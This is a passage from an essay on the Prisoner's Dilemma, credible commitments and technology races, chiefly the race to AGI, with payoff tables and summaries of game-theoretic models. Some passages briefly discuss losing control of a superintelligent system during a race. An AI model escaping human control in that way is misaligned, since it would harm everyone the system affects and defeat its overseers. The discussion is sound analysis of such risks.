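# The Prisoner's Dilemma and Credible Commitments in Technology Competition

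## The Prisoner's Dilemma and the idea of a credible promise

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if they cooperate than if they act against each other. It comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose. Economists and political scientists apply it to arms races, price wars, overfishing and other cases in which people understand their common interest but fail to act on it. One such case is competition over dangerous technology, in which two governments or two companies may both build a technology even though each would rather neither built it than both did.

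The obvious remedy is for each side to promise to hold back if the other does. Such promises are easy to make, but a side may have no reason to keep one when the time comes. A promise or threat is a credible commitment if its maker will then have reason to carry it out, or no way to escape it. Much of the argument about technology races is about whether rivals need such commitments and whether they can make them.

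### From RAND to the prisoners

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in January 1950 at the RAND Corporation, which had recruited mathematicians after the Second World War to study military strategy. They wanted to know whether people would play the way the new idea of equilibrium predicted. An equilibrium, which textbooks usually call a "Nash equilibrium" after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. To test the prediction, they looked for a case in which equilibrium play would be conspicuously unprofitable, and had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row.

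*On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth, 1993) sets out the stakes in full, and they were in pennies. In each round, mutual cooperation paid one player half a cent and the other a full cent. Mutual defection paid them nothing and half a cent. Defecting alone earned the first player one cent or the second player two cents, and cost the partner a cent. The only equilibrium is to defect in every round. Over a hundred rounds, that would have earned the players nothing and 50 cents, while steady cooperation would have earned them 50 cents and a dollar. They finished with 40 cents and 65 cents, a little over half of the extra money they could have earned by cooperating throughout.

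Flood and Dresher took this as evidence against the equilibrium prediction, and Flood's *Some Experimental Games* (1958) proposed adding a "split-the-difference principle" to the theory. Nash, who had commented on a draft, disagreed about what the experiment tested. He wrote that a hundred rounds between the same two people amount to one long game, since each can react to the other's earlier choices. He expected quite different results if the players changed partners and learned nothing of past choices until the end. Flood and Dresher printed his comment but kept their own interpretation. Nash's argument was stronger, because two people who will play each other ninety-nine more times are in a different position from two people who meet once.

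A few months later, in May 1950, the Princeton mathematician Albert Tucker had to explain the game to an audience of psychologists at Stanford, and he wrote a one-page handout about two men whom the police hold separately on a joint charge. *Does the Prisoner's Dilemma Refute the Coase Theorem?* (Guerra-Pujol and Martínez-García, 2014) quotes his terms. If one man confesses and the other does not, the confessor gets a reward of one unit and the other is fined two. If both confess, each is fined one. If neither confesses, both go clear. Each man is better off confessing whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they both confess than if they both stay silent. Tucker called the handout "A Two-Person Dilemma". The name "Prisoner's Dilemma" first appeared in print in 1957, in a book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*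 (1997). Raiffa had been trying out the same game at about the same time as Flood and Dresher, and he suspected that economists had known of the underlying problem for years.

### Two states and one table

In this version of the dilemma, two states, A and B, replace the prisoners. Each must decide whether to develop a new dual-use technology, meaning one with both civilian and military uses, or both beneficial and harmful ones. Restraint means holding back from the dangerous development, and racing means going ahead with it. The states choose once, at the same time, without knowing each other's choice. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

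| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The temptation payoff, T, is what a state gets by racing while its rival holds back (5 here). The reward, R, is what each state gets when both hold back (3). The punishment, P, is what each gets when both race (1). The sucker's payoff, S, is what a state gets by holding back while its rival races (0). Any game with T > R > P > S is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters in a single round.

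If B restrains, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. Racing therefore strictly dominates restraint, meaning that it yields more whatever the rival does. The same holds for B, so both race and each gets 1, when mutual restraint would have given each 3. Mutual racing is also the only equilibrium, because it is the only outcome from which neither state can gain by switching alone. A state that stopped racing would drop from 1 to 0. From mutual restraint, either state gains 2 by switching to racing, and when one state races alone, the other gains 1 by joining in.

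Each player needs to know only its own payoffs to see that racing is dominant, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. A has reason to race even if it does not think B is hostile, irrational or likely to race. Suppose A believes B will hold back with probability p. Restraint then earns A an average of 3p, and racing earns 5p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 4p. With these payoffs, racing earns 1 + p more on average. This advantage is positive for every p and grows as A trusts B more, so it is largest when A is certain that B will hold back.

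The dilemma does not require selfish governments either. The payoffs stand for whatever a government cares about, which can include the welfare of foreigners. Two governments with admirable but different goals can each do worse by those goals than if both had held back. R is also greater than the average of T and S (3 against 2.5), so when play repeats, the two states cannot do better by taking turns at racing alone than by both holding back every time.

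The two states also do not need identical payoffs. Both can end up racing even if racing is the dominant strategy for only one of them. Suppose B would get only 2 from racing alone, less than the 3 it gets from mutual restraint. B would then prefer to restrain as long as A does. But A's payoffs have not changed, so A will race. If B knows this, it will race too, because it gets 1 from racing and 0 from restraining alone.

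### Why an ordinary promise changes nothing

The police in Tucker's story keep the prisoners apart, but letting them talk would not by itself remove the dilemma. Governments can talk and still face it. Suppose states A and B each promise restraint the day before they choose. If breaking the promise carries no penalty, the payoffs stay the same. If A believes B's promise, it expects 5 from racing and 3 from restraining. If A doubts the promise, it expects 1 from racing and 0 from restraining. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same holds for B. Since each state can work this out about the other, neither has reason to rely on the other's promise.

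If a state that promises restraint and then races loses 3 units, perhaps by forfeiting a deposit, racing yields 2 instead of 5 against a restrained rival and −2 instead of 1 against a racing one. Restraint is then the better choice in both cases, and neither state incurs the penalty. The penalty must exceed 2, the gap between T and R, or a state still gains by racing against a rival that keeps its promise. It must also apply to both states, because if only A faces it, B races and gets 5 while A gets 0.

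The economist Thomas Schelling built much of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) on the idea that a side can gain by limiting its own later choices. The chapter that introduces this idea began as the article *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956), which argues that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind ...". Schelling's example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. Announcing a limit of $16,000 achieves little, because the seller knows that the buyer would go higher. But the buyer could make an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would then leave him $2,000 worse off than not buying, so he would refuse. A seller who can see the bet must take $16,000 or lose the sale.

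Schelling saw a weakness in this arrangement. The seller might find the third party and offer a modest sum to release the buyer. A commitment is only as strong as it is hard to undo, and it has no effect if the other side never learns of it.

The house buyer and the seller are fighting over who gets more, but rivals who would both gain from restraint need a promise that each can hold the other to. Schelling's example is the corporation's legal "right" to be sued. No company wants a lawsuit, but a company that nobody could sue would have trouble borrowing money or signing a contract, because others would have little reason to trust its word. He thought such a binding promise necessary wherever an agreement leaves "any incentive to cheat". In the table above, a rival that breaks an agreement on mutual restraint raises its own payoff by 2.

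Schelling thought credible promises were hard to make. A kidnapper may want to free his victim, and the victim may be desperate to promise silence, yet neither may find a way to make the promise binding. In a later edition of his book, Schelling (1980) calls it a remarkable fact that neither persons nor nations have any simple, universal way to bind themselves. Companies can at least go to court, but no court can reliably force an unwilling government to comply, so which states can commit, and how, remains an open question.

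### Games with the payoffs in another order

Everything so far rests on the order T > R > P > S. Reorder the payoffs and the advice changes, sometimes completely.

In a trust dilemma (also called a stag hunt or assurance game), each side prefers restraint if the other restrains and racing if the other races, so R > T and P > S. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, and each side's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do.

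In Chicken, each side does best to race if the other holds back, but to hold back if the other races, because mutual racing is the worst outcome for both (T > R > S > P). Each side wants to convince the other that it will race no matter what, and the danger is that both commit to racing at once.

In the Harmony game, restraint is best whatever the rival does (R > T and S > P). The two sides need no agreement, since each would hold back anyway.

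In Deadlock, each side does best by racing, whatever the rival does, and both prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint (T > P > R > S). Neither therefore has reason to seek an agreement to restrain.

The numbers below produce each game with few changes to the original table. The last column excludes strategies in which a side chooses at random.

| Game | T | R | P | S | Equilibrium outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
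| Prisoner's Dilemma | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | both race |
| Trust dilemma | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | both restrain, or both race |
| Chicken | 5 | 3 | −1 | 0 | one races and the other restrains |
| Harmony | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0 | both restrain |
| Deadlock | 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | both race |

Changing a single payoff can turn the Prisoner's Dilemma into a different game. If being first turns out to be worth less than expected, so that T falls from 5 to 2, the game becomes a trust dilemma. If a race carries a serious risk of disaster for both sides, so that P falls from 1 to −1, it becomes Chicken. A weak penalty for racing can also produce Chicken. A fine of 1.5, for example, reduces the payoff from racing alone to 3.5 and the payoff from mutual racing to −0.5.

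An observer who sees two states racing cannot tell from that alone whether they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, Deadlock, or a trust dilemma in which each expects the other to race. The difference matters because an agreement would be pointless in Deadlock, would need enforcement in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and might need little more than reassurance in a trust dilemma.

### The security dilemma and dual-use technology

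States can end up with payoffs like these even when none of them wants a war. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the best-known explanation in 1978, using the term "security dilemma", which John Herz had coined in 1950. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. They respond in kind, and all of them end up less secure than they began. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) notes in a survey of coordination failures that Jervis treated the problem both as a Prisoner's Dilemma and as a stag hunt. The security dilemma therefore explains why frightened states arm but leaves open which of the two games they are in.

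The problem is worst when nobody can tell offensive from defensive capabilities, as Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) point out in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They then model two countries that must decide whether to accelerate their work on AI.

Dual-use technology has that property almost by definition. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs. Researchers who study a pathogen to make a vaccine learn much that would also help a weapons programme. A rival may be able to see the building, equipment and staff but still have to guess their purpose. Restraint also requires a greater sacrifice than it would for a pure weapon, because a state that gives up the dangerous use may have to give up part of the useful one.

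### Where the views divide

People who accept all of this still reach opposite conclusions about technology races, mostly because they disagree on three questions. The first is what the payoffs are. They depend on how much a side would gain by arriving first and how bad a race would be for everyone, and they determine whether T exceeds R. The second is whether the rivals choose once or repeatedly. Nash raised this about Flood and Dresher's two players, and it matters because a state that expects further dealings has something to lose by cheating. The third is what each side can observe of the other, since neither a penalty nor retaliation can deter a breach that the other side will never notice, or will notice too late to respond.

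## The case that racing is each side's best choice

A country that holds back while its rival advances starts losing at once, and may lose markets, military strength and influence over how others use the technology. The danger of going ahead is less certain, and it would harm both countries whichever of them caused it. A country that gives up the race therefore bears all the losses from restraint but removes only part of the danger, because its rival may still create it. People can accept this central argument for racing without thinking that the technology is safe.

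The builders of the first atomic bomb reasoned in much the same way. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear reaction could ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the US government to delay for more calculations and tests. The calculations showed that ignition was improbable, but Teller and his colleagues kept worrying until the first test was over. The government pressed ahead partly because it did not know how far Germany had got with its own bomb, according to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023).

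Recent versions of the argument mostly concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all tasks that matter to an economy or an army. According to a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Washington and Beijing both know that AGI is unsafe but are more afraid that the other will get it first. The same logic applies to companies. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

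Suppose, using invented numbers, that reaching AGI first is worth 50 to a firm if no catastrophe follows, and that whoever wins, there is a 40% chance of a catastrophe in which every firm loses 100. The winner's expected payoff is 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100, or −10, while a firm that lets a rival win expects −40. Each firm therefore tries to win, although all of them would be better off at 0 if nobody built AGI.

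Some experimental evidence suggests that the fear of being left behind drives risky choices. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which unsafe development was faster than safe development. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a one-in-five chance of being the last. The researchers tested whether players respond mainly to the level of risk, their own taste for risk or their position in the race, and found that falling behind drove unsafe choices. But the risk they varied fell only on the individual player, so the experiment is better evidence about the fear of losing than about how people treat a shared danger.

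### The RAND model

Abraham and colleagues turned the argument into a model with four quantities. Two countries choose once, at the same time, whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace (restraint) or at an accelerated pace with less attention to risk (racing). Restraint here means building AGI more carefully, and neither country gives up building it. Exactly one of them builds AGI first.

The first country to develop AGI receives payoff A, and the other receives payoff B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the restrained country still has a chance x of being first, where x is between 0 and 0.5. If either country races, both suffer a harm c, which covers misuse of the technology, loss of control over it and conflict between great powers.

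Take A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3. The table gives one country's expected payoff for two values of c.

| Outcome for the country | Formula | c = 1 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone (T) | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| Both restrain (R) | 0.5A + 0.5B | 6 | 6 |
| Both race (P) | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 5 | 4 |
| It restrains alone (S) | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 3.4 | 2.4 |

When c = 1, racing earns 6.6 instead of 6 against a restrained rival and 5 instead of 3.4 against a racing one. Racing is dominant, and both countries end up with 5 when they could have had 6. In general, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when

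(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is what a country gains by racing when the other does not. Racing raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, and being first is worth A − B more than not being first. Here the gain is 0.2 × 8, or 1.6, which exceeds the cost of 1.

When c = 2, a country whose rival restrains gets 6 by restraining and 5.6 by racing, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium and the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma. The race may still continue, because a country whose rival races gets 4 by racing and only 2.4 by restraining.

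Which of these two games the countries are playing can depend on a very small difference in how likely they think a catastrophe is. If a catastrophe would cost each country 100, then c = 1 means a 1% chance of catastrophe and c = 2 means a 2% chance. Nobody can estimate the danger of an unbuilt technology that finely. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the risks and benefits alike. But if one puts the chance at 1% and the other at 2%, the first will race whatever its rival does, and the second, knowing this, will race in response, so one government's alarm is not enough to end the dilemma.

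The threshold also depends on the prizes. If the winner had to share the benefits, so that B rose from 2 to 6, a country would gain only 0.8 by racing alone, and a cost of 1 would be enough to end the dilemma. That cost would also be enough if racing hardly improved a country's chances, since at x = 0.45, with the original prizes, the gain is 0.4.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The assumption that somebody will develop AGI excludes a ban, under which neither country builds it. Suppose instead that restraint means a ban, and that each country values a world without AGI at 6, the same as mutual restraint in the table. A country that breaks the ban then has no competitor, so if it is certain to succeed, it gets A − c, which is 9 when c = 1 and 8 when c = 2. The dilemma now persists until c reaches 4, rather than 1.6. Countries have more to gain by cheating on a ban than on an agreement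 to go slowly, unless they value a world without AGI at much more than 6.

How the model treats the cost c matters even more. Both countries bear it in full as soon as either one races, even if the careful country gets there first. A country whose rival is racing therefore bears c whether or not it races too, so the danger, however great, gives it no reason to hold back.

Suppose instead that the cost arises only if a racing country wins. Restraint then reduces the danger even if the rival races, because the restrained country has a 30% chance of winning. With c = 2, the payoffs are 6.2 for racing alone, 6 for mutual restraint, 4 for mutual racing and 3 for restraining alone. The game is again a Prisoner's Dilemma, because a country that races alone might lose and so avoid the cost. But once c exceeds about 5.3, restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does. If the danger depends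 on who wins, people who expect a severe catastrophe have a reason for restraint that the original model rules out.

Two racing countries might also create more danger than one. If the danger lowers payoffs by 1 when one country races and by 3 when both do, each country gets 3 from mutual racing, less than the 3.4 it would get by restraining alone. The game is then Chicken, and a country that is sure its rival will race should hold back. Abraham and colleagues list this among the changes that would alter their game. They add that haste might cause small accidents and a public backlash that slows the racing country. If that happened often enough, racing would not even improve its chance of being first.

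In this model, racing is the best choice when being first brings a large advantage, racing makes being first much more likely, and one country's restraint does little to make the world safer.

### Trading safety for speed

A developer can also cut its precautions a little at a time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety is also the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster, so a winner with safety of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

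A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and μ. When μ is small, the teams are close in capability and their precautions decide the race.

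In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose one of n teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), and if this exceeds 1, the teams take full precautions.

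With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5. Each has a 50% chance of winning and, if it wins, a 50% chance of success, so its expected payoff is 0.25. The result resembles a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each team's expected payoff would be 0.5 if both took full precautions.

The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to this case and to three variations. The last three columns give the probability of disaster, depending on what the teams know about capabilities.

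| μ | Enmity | Teams | They know nothing | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Adding teams raises the risk here because each team then has a smaller chance of winning, and so has less to lose by being reckless. Enmity also raises the risk because it makes losing to a rival worse.

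A team that knows it is weak has reason to gamble, since precautions would take away what little chance it has of winning. If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader sets its safety at its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1, a lead of 0.2 leaves an 80% chance of disaster, and a lead of 1 leaves none. The danger is greatest when the top two teams are evenly matched and know it.

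These effects have exceptions. At lower enmity, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge (third row). Extra teams can also reduce the risk when each knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, for example, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five. Only weak teams gamble in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

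A state that falls behind does not always gamble on a risky technology either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy a technology before they have learned to minimise its risks. In the model, a lagging state waits until it catches up with the leader before using the risky technology, provided that the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. We therefore need to know the size of the lead and the degree of hostility before we can say that a laggard will race.

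### Knowing what a rival can do, and what it is doing

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the higher score always wins, which makes a small lead matter more than it would in most real research. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption in a model of two states, where a lead only improves the odds of winning, by an amount that depends on what they call decisiveness. By their formula, a lead of 0.1 in performance gives a state a 52% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, 65% when it is 6, and more than 99% when it is 50.

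This changes the result about information. When states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high, above about 6 in their main example. Below that, public knowledge makes the race safer. States that do not know even their own capability still take no more risk than states that do.

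Decisiveness probably rises as a technology gets closer to working. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the US government could forecast the remaining work fairly accurately. It raised spending on the project to 0.4% of national income by 1944. If AI follows the same pattern, publishing what each side can do will be safest early on, before there is a clear path to the goal.

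Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser's carelessness adds to the danger, as it might if both states run risky tests during the race. The more the loser contributes, the more dangerous the race becomes. Each state's own precautions then do less to protect it, so it takes fewer.

All these results concern knowledge of a rival's capability, which is different from knowledge of whether the rival is keeping an agreement. A state might know how many researchers and computers its rival has without knowing whether they are working on a forbidden project. It might also confirm that one project has stopped without learning how quickly the rival could restart it. So the finding that knowing a rival's capability can make a race more dangerous is not an argument against checking compliance.

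Abraham and colleagues argue that such checks can help, because in all their games a country wants to race if it expects its rival to race. How much they help depends on the payoffs. With c = 2 in the RAND model, a country that can confirm its rival's restraint has reason to restrain as well, since restraint earns it 6 and racing earns 5.6. With c = 1, it has reason to race even after confirming its rival's restraint, since racing earns 6.6 and restraint still earns 6. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, checking compliance achieves nothing unless something also punishes a breach.

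It can be hard for a laboratory to warn of a danger without also revealing something about its progress. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that can publish proof that its research has uncovered a danger. The warning lets others prepare defences. It contains nothing about the laboratory's progress, but dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a competitor may conclude that it is falling behind and speed up. Laboratories that would lose the most if a competitor sped up stay silent more often. Paying laboratories to report leads to more warnings, but over much of the model's range it also makes the competitor more likely to speed up after each one.

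Ding's opening example is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding acknowledges that public records do not show whether the warning changed OpenAI's plans. There is better evidence that OpenAI reacted to rumours of progress. It reported that it had started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing that somebody else had made a breakthrough.

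### When a rival's strength is itself a loss

In the RAND model, the country that comes second still benefits, because it can use the technology once the other has built it. A defence ministry, however, might see any gain by its rival as a loss. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models this rivalry by measuring a state's security as its own capability minus ψ (psi) times its rival's, where ψ is how much each unit of the rival's capability reduces the state's security.

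Under this formula, an extra unit of capability adds one unit of security whatever the rival does. If building it costs nothing, racing is always the dominant strategy, but the result is a Prisoner's Dilemma only if ψ is greater than 1. Suppose racing adds 10 units of capability. With ψ = 1.2, two states that both race each lose 2 units of security (10 − 12) and would have done better if neither had raced. With ψ = 0.8, each gains 2 units (10 − 8), so both prefer racing together to standing still together, and the game is Deadlock.

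The formula has no term for a catastrophe that harms both states, and adding one can change the answer again. If any racing lowers both states' payoffs by 3, then with ψ = 0.8 a state gets −1 from mutual racing and 7 from racing alone, so the Deadlock becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the reduction is more than 10, a state no longer gains by racing alone. Two governments could therefore agree about how much they fear each other and still disagree about whether to race, if one of them leaves the shared danger out of its calculation.

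### How much being first is worth

Each of these models needs a value for winning, and history suggests that people often set it too high. The United States had a monopoly on atomic bombs from its first test in July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. The United States dropped two bombs on Japan in the last days of the war, but its monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from tightening its hold on eastern Europe, blockading West Berlin or building a bomb with the help of stolen American designs.

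Later leads were shorter. The United States first tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union followed in 1953. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. The shock led President Eisenhower to give a delayed satellite project higher priority, and the United States launched its first satellite about four months after Sputnik. Being first brought prestige and sometimes leverage, but not control over the rival.

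Supporters of racing can reply that the American monopoly shows only what one government chose to do with an early and scarce weapon. A government more willing to threaten its rival might have gained more. Four years without a rival is also a long time in a technology that improves quickly. The monopoly is good evidence that a large lead doesn't always bring domination, but weaker evidence that it never could.

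Governments can also be wrong about who is ahead. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping to persuade the United States that it had already lost. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States responded by building faster. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

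Emery-Xu and colleagues use the episode to show how private information can drive a race when the real gap is wide. They chose each of their four cases to illustrate a different combination of secrecy and distance between rivals, so the cases cannot test the model. Still, better knowledge of Soviet missiles in 1958 seems unlikely to have made the Americans build faster. Similarly, Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to look into atomic weapons, wrote in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail to build one.

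A lead in AI can't be measured by counting, as a lead in missiles can. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is not easily counted and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Any estimate of how many months one developer trails another depends on which tests people use and whether they compare public models or companies' internal ones. Such an estimate is also a poor guide to A − B, since a few months might be worth a great deal or almost nothing.

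### Decisive advantage and the replies

The argument for racing to AGI usually assumes that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for complete world domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt this. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability and suggest that domination might require a wide gap, such as level 30 against level 15. Advocates of racing seem to assume instead that, at some level, an AI could dominate even one from the level just below. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons, which a country with better AI would still have to manufacture.

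Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons why such a gap would be hard to open. Pushing the frontier may be harder than catching up with it, especially if followers can train their own models on the leader's outputs (distillation). A rival state could also steal the leading model. People generally rate AI companies' security at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where level 5 can withstand the most determined attacks by well-resourced states. And a state that feared imminent domination might sabotage the leader's project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that better security could weaken the last two reasons.

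In their payoff tables, they start with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. They first lower P to 1 because racing increases the risk of catastrophe. This makes mutual racing worse, but it is still the only equilibrium. They then lower T to 3 because a decisive advantage is uncertain. T now equals R, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

This is true only in the strict sense. At T = 3, racing does as well as restraint against a restrained rival and better against a racing one (1 instead of 0). If a country sees a 10% chance that its rival will race, restraint earns it 2.7 on average and racing earns 2.8. Any doubt about the rival makes racing the better choice. A country has good reason to restrain itself only if T is below R. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against putting much weight on the specific numbers, but their conclusion depends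 on an exact tie between T and R. They could lower T below R by counting more of the danger that a lone racer creates for itself, which their tables leave out.

The most serious objection to their argument is that a small lead might grow. If AI systems take over AI research, each generation could build the next one faster (an "intelligence explosion"), and a lead of months could become the wide gap that domination requires. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would make developers more likely to lose control, and a state cannot dominate others with an AI it does not control. This risk lowers the value of winning, but it does not show that a lead would stay small, and a government that expects its rival to run the same risk anyway would not be reassured.

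Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race partly for the sake of safety, because a country with a "healthy lead" could give up some of it to take precautions. The model of Armstrong and colleagues partly supports him, since a leader with a wide lead takes full precautions. But in the same model a leader with a narrow lead takes hardly any, so racing without gaining a wide lead produces the most dangerous outcome. Rendall and colleagues, including the two who wrote the earlier critique, object that Aschenbrenner also has to assume that China would not attack first and that the US government would use its lead for safety. They doubt the second assumption because the Trump administration has sought dominance in AI while showing little concern for whether such systems would do what people intend.

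Analysts also disagree about whether an advanced AI could overcome nuclear weapons, which protect even a much weaker state from conquest. Some fear that it could find submarines and mobile missile launchers or build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could defeat such efforts and that even a superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome them. If he is right, being first would bring much less than domination, though it could still bring large economic and military gains. This could affect a government's decision to race only if the government believed him.

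Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also denied in 2025 that a race to AGI was under way. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many developers published their models for anyone to download. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still saw no clear sign that China was determined to race to superintelligence. Such evidence matters if T is below R, because the game is then a trust dilemma, in which each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If racing were dominant, it would be the best choice whatever the other side did.

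## The case that rivals face a problem of trust

A country that wins a race and then loses control of what it has built shares in the disaster. If such a disaster is likely enough, racing alone becomes worse than mutual restraint (T falls below R), and the countries are in a trust dilemma, where the main obstacle to restraint is distrust.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) apply this argument to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly every cognitive task. Their opponents assume that ASI would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. Katzke and Futerman do not defend these premises, but argue that if both are true, a race is extremely dangerous even for the winner.

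One danger is war. An ASI that gave a state a decisive advantage over a nuclear power would have to neutralise that power's nuclear weapons, so a nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its survival while there was still time to stop it. The rival might attack data centres or chip factories with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, and gamble that the war would stay limited. The racing state could avoid this danger if its rival had not noticed what ASI could do, but then the rival would not be racing. The state could try to keep the project secret, but such large buildings and power supplies are hard to hide. Or the rival might not attack because it expected to win the race, but then the race would be close and neither side would have time to spare for safety.

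Another danger is losing control of the system, which becomes more likely if a decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in capability. A system able to defeat any army would be the most dangerous one to lose control of. Even an obedient system would give a few people enormous power. Katzke and Futerman think a successful American project could end the liberal democracy it was meant to defend, because the people in charge of it would also have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens.

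The threat of war is probably the weakest part of this argument. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine that China or the United States would go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless, and they expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack would be more likely if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving. The argument also doesn't settle the matter for a government that expects only a modest advantage from advanced AI, because the prize and the dangers are then both smaller and either could outweigh the other.

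### Where the game changes

A simple model shows how dangerous a race must be before T falls below R. Two states can each try to build a technology or hold back. If neither builds it, both get 0. If one builds it safely, the winner gains W and the other loses L. With probability q, the winner causes a catastrophe instead, and both lose D. When both race, each has an even chance of winning. In the table, W = 1, L = 1 and D = 9, so each state loses nine times as much in a catastrophe as it would gain by winning.

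| Outcome for the state | Formula | q = 5% | q = 12% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone (T) | (1 − q)W − qD | 0.5 | −0.2 | −1 |
| Both restrain (R) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race (P) | (1 − q)(W − L)/2 − qD | −0.45 | −1.08 | −1.8 |
| It restrains alone (S) | −(1 − q)L − qD | −1.4 | −1.96 | −2.6 |

Racing alone is worse than mutual restraint when the expected loss, qD, exceeds the expected gain, (1 − q)W. Rearranging gives

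q > W/(W + D).

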